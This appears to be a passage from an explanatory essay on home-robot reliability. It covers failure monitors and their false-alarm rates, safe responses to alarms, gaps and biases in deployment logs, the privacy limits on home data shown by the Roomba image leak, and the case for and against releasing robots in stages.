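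The same design can miss mistakes that a policy makes confidently, because the second score stays low in those cases. The models in *EnvTrap* usually acted in dangerous scenes exactly as they had in safe ones, so FIPER would probably have raised no alarm in many of those scenes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes another monitor, Sentinel, which checks for plans that contradict each other from one moment to the next. Sentinel could also miss a mistake that a policy makes consistently and confidently.

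### Missed failures and false alarms

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They altered some of the objects and positions. The table gives the averages for three ways of raising the alarm.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
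| Both scores high, strict thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, strict thresholds | 98% | 82% | 8% |

Catching more failures, and catching them earlier, also means more false alarms. Even when both scores had to be high to trigger an alarm, the strict thresholds wrongly flagged 16% of successful runs, although the researchers had set them to allow between 1% and 10%. This is probably because many of the test runs differed from the recorded ones, as runs in customers' homes would.

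When failures are uncommon, most alarms are false. Suppose the kitchen robot fails in 5% of runs and has a monitor with these rates. In 1,000 runs, the sensitive version would catch about 46 of the 50 failures but also interrupt about 330 good runs, so only one alarm in eight would be correct. A family whose robot does ten runs a day would get about three false alarms daily. The strict version would reduce that to one or two a day but miss 14 of the 50 failures.

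Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend reporting false alarms per day, staff workload and the time it takes to recover from a fault. They warn that care staff may switch off even a technically capable system if its alerts add to their work.

The thresholds also depend on how well the data match the workplace, which is what the monitor is supposed to check. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing monitor on a real robot arm amid clutter, new objects and changed lighting. With the policy π0, the monitor's F1 score was 0.41. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. Training the monitor and setting its thresholds with deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions raised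 the score to 0.54. But a rule that predicts failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

With a second policy, the altered data raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. These are averages over nine threshold settings. A well-chosen setting might do better, but to choose it a maker needs runs that resemble those in customers' homes. A monitor is therefore a useful backup for a maker that already knows a good deal about those homes, but a poor substitute for that knowledge.

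### When stopping does harm

An alarm helps only if the robot has something safe to do next. The arm that spilled its water by stopping abruptly shows that stopping can be the wrong choice. Tsai and colleagues point out that an abrupt stop could also protect the robot's arm while leaving a caught lamp cord under tension. They add that a robot must secure whatever it is holding before it abandons a task, for example by steadying a full container or setting it down. They count an unfinished task as a safe outcome if it ends in a stable state without harm.

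Each response has its own requirements. Slowing down leaves more time but does not remove the danger. Asking for help requires somebody who can give it, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that private homes, unlike care homes, usually have no staff on site and very little technical support. Setting down a hot pan requires a clear, heatproof surface within reach. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues note that the drone must not make an emergency landing on a busy road.

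False alarms can therefore be hazardous. If one run in ten involves a hot or full container, three false alarms a day would interrupt the robot with such a load about once every three days. A maker would have to test these interruptions as thoroughly as the chores, with different loads and in different homes.

Römer and colleagues report detection times as a share of the longest permitted run, not as seconds before something breaks, so their published times do not show whether an alarm comes early enough. An alarm 30% of the way through a run might leave a minute to put a pan down, or come just after it has fallen.

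### Turning logs into a better description

Suppose the kitchen robot's logs show 200 stops on rugs. If rugs are more common than the maker assumed, the maker should change their share $w_i$ in the formula for overall success. If rugs are as common as expected but cause more failures, the maker should change the success rate $a_i$. If most of the stops were on rugs with long fringes, which nobody had listed, the maker should add these rugs to the description. Like adding steam in the earlier example, this would lower the coverage figure and make it more accurate.

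To tell these cases apart, the maker also needs to know how many rugs the robot crossed without trouble, which is missing from logs that keep only failures. Sinha and colleagues note that a fleet produces more data than anyone can store or label, and that saving data only when something goes wrong is not enough, because whole-system failures are rare even when individual components often err. They suggest choosing the inputs the model is most uncertain about. Those inputs are good for retraining but unrepresentative by design, so a maker should also keep a small random sample of ordinary runs to estimate frequencies.

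A robot's log can be wrong. During the 41-minute run in Munich, the litter robot logged 219 collected items, though Memmesheimer and colleagues had placed only 23 there. Most of the difference was litter already lying in the park, but the software had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts. A maker relying on that log would have overestimated both the amount of litter and the robot's success.

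People notice some failures that robots cannot. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) gives misrecognized objects and misheard speech as examples. Its method lets the user correct the robot with a single operation, which raised task success in an experiment. Each correction could also label a failure that would otherwise look like a success in the log.

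But people also work around faults without reporting them. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two small humanoids that staffed a university help desk for about a month in 2019. Sometimes the conversation froze while the robot's arms kept moving, and a minder would reset it. One day no minder was free, and the robot's joints overheated. A minder later let them cool, rebooted the robot and put it back to work without a fix, since that was preferable to taking it out of service. Failures in that deployment led only to discarded data. A family that restarts its robot every few days would leave even less evidence of the faults.

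Even engineers struggle to keep complete records. The Kelo developers reported 238 test runs, but Ortega and colleagues could match only about half of them to a log file by name. The developers had built a tool to link tests, faults and requirements, but used it only occasionally because filling it in took too long.

The causes of failures are also easy to misread. In *Faulty Coffees* (2026), a study of a robot barista, staff had trouble starting the system because their instructions lacked a step. A log entry reading "robot did not start" would have wrongly implied a fault in the machine.

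### Who and what the logs leave out

The first customers for a home robot probably have more money, more space and more patience with technology than later buyers. A maker can reweight the logs to correct for this, as with the trial homes, but it has no logs from kinds of household that have not bought the robot.

Customers also change what they ask for. *RFM-HRI* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this, citing earlier work arguing that how a robot handles failures affects people's willingness to use it again. Suppose the kitchen robot starts at the 70.5% success rate calculated earlier, with seven in ten kitchens cluttered. After it breaks a few cups, families begin to tidy the counter first or do cluttered kitchens themselves, until only two runs in ten involve clutter. The logged success rate rises to 88% although the robot has not improved. Clutter would also be uncommon in an environment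 model based on those logs.

Engineers can cause the same bias. Hawes and colleagues restricted their robots to routes known to be good and marked other areas off limits. This was sensible, but it means their logs contain little information about the areas the robots avoided.

Near misses are the largest gap in the logs. If a robot leaves a glass a centimetre from the edge of the counter, or a child pulls a hand out of its way just in time, the log still records a completed task. A maker could have the robot record how close it came to people and edges, but only for dangers that the maker has thought of and the robot can sense.

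Remote operation also makes a robot's record harder to interpret. When 1X opened orders for its NEO home humanoid in October 2025, it offered sessions in which an employee would remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Such sessions provide demonstrations from customers' homes, which are otherwise hard to get. But a chore that a person completed remotely doesn't show how reliable the policy is, so the log has to record who was in control. Remote control can also add hazards. Memmesheimer and colleagues found that the litter robot moved faster under remote control than on its own, and hit hard enough to exceed the acceptable force.

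### Privacy as a limit on home data

Video is the most informative record of a home, but also the one families have most reason to refuse. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that private pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner had reached social media groups. One showed a woman on a toilet. The robots had taken the pictures in 2020, in homes where people had agreed to the recording. iRobot sent such images to Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, and contract workers in Venezuela posted some of them online. iRobot said the robots were special development models that it did not sell to consumers.

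The J7 was designed to recognize and avoid cords and pet waste, which robot vacuum cleaners had often failed to do. A maker can hardly teach a robot to do this without pictures of ordinary, untidy floors. The people whose homes were recorded had consented, but they had no control over the workers who later looked at the images.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend processing images on the robot, storing summaries instead of raw data, blurring views when detail is unnecessary, and giving people visible controls over consent. Each measure protects the household but gives engineers less information. A robot can report that a kitchen has a rug without sending a picture, but only if someone included rugs in the list of things to report. If nobody thought to include steam, the summary will omit it. The robot could also send its unfamiliarity score, from which engineers could tell that something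 in the kitchen was new but not what it was.

As in home trials, refusals to be recorded can skew the data. If families with young children turn off recording more often than others, toddlers will be underrepresented. A practical compromise is to collect summaries from every robot that is allowed to send them, and video only from a smaller group of volunteers who are paid, can delete their recordings and know who will see them.

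### Whether to release in stages

A maker can sell its robot to a few households first, learn from their homes and then expand. People disagree about whether this is a responsible way to learn the deployment distribution. In its favour, no other method samples that distribution directly. Sinha and colleagues expect retraining on operational data to bring training data closer to the conditions of use, and Ortega and colleagues found that early exposure to real environments narrowed the gap between development and deployment.

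The objection is that customers then live with a system whose safety nobody has yet shown. The Kelo developers analysed hazards using ISO 13482 and other standards before running the field tests themselves, but a customer is alone with the robot. Tsai and colleagues warn that greater capability can bring a robot into more dangerous situations without any evidence that its protections work there. Even if the buyer accepts that risk, a toddler or a visitor has not agreed to it.

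Injury-free use in a small first stage can show that harm is rare per run, but it may not show that a larger rollout is safe. Suppose 100 households use the robot ten times a day for 30 days, and nobody is hurt in those 30,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three suggests that the robot probably harms someone in fewer than one run in 10,000. If the maker then expands to 10,000 households, the robots will make 100,000 runs a day, and that rate would still allow up to ten injuries daily. A dangerous condition present in up to 3% of homes could also have been absent from all 100 homes in the first stage.

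When a maker releases a robot in stages, a first stage without incidents is weak evidence about rare injuries, though it is useful for learning about rugs and counters. The maker should probably order the stages by the severity of possible harm as well as the number of homes. The robot can handle towels and toys early, because a failure mostly wastes time and the maker can learn how common clutter is in customers' homes at little risk. Hot pans, glassware and work near small children should wait until the maker has other evidence that the robot is safe with them, such as physical limits on its force and tests with dummies. The maker should also decide in advance which events will halt the expansion, because customers will already be waiting when one happens.
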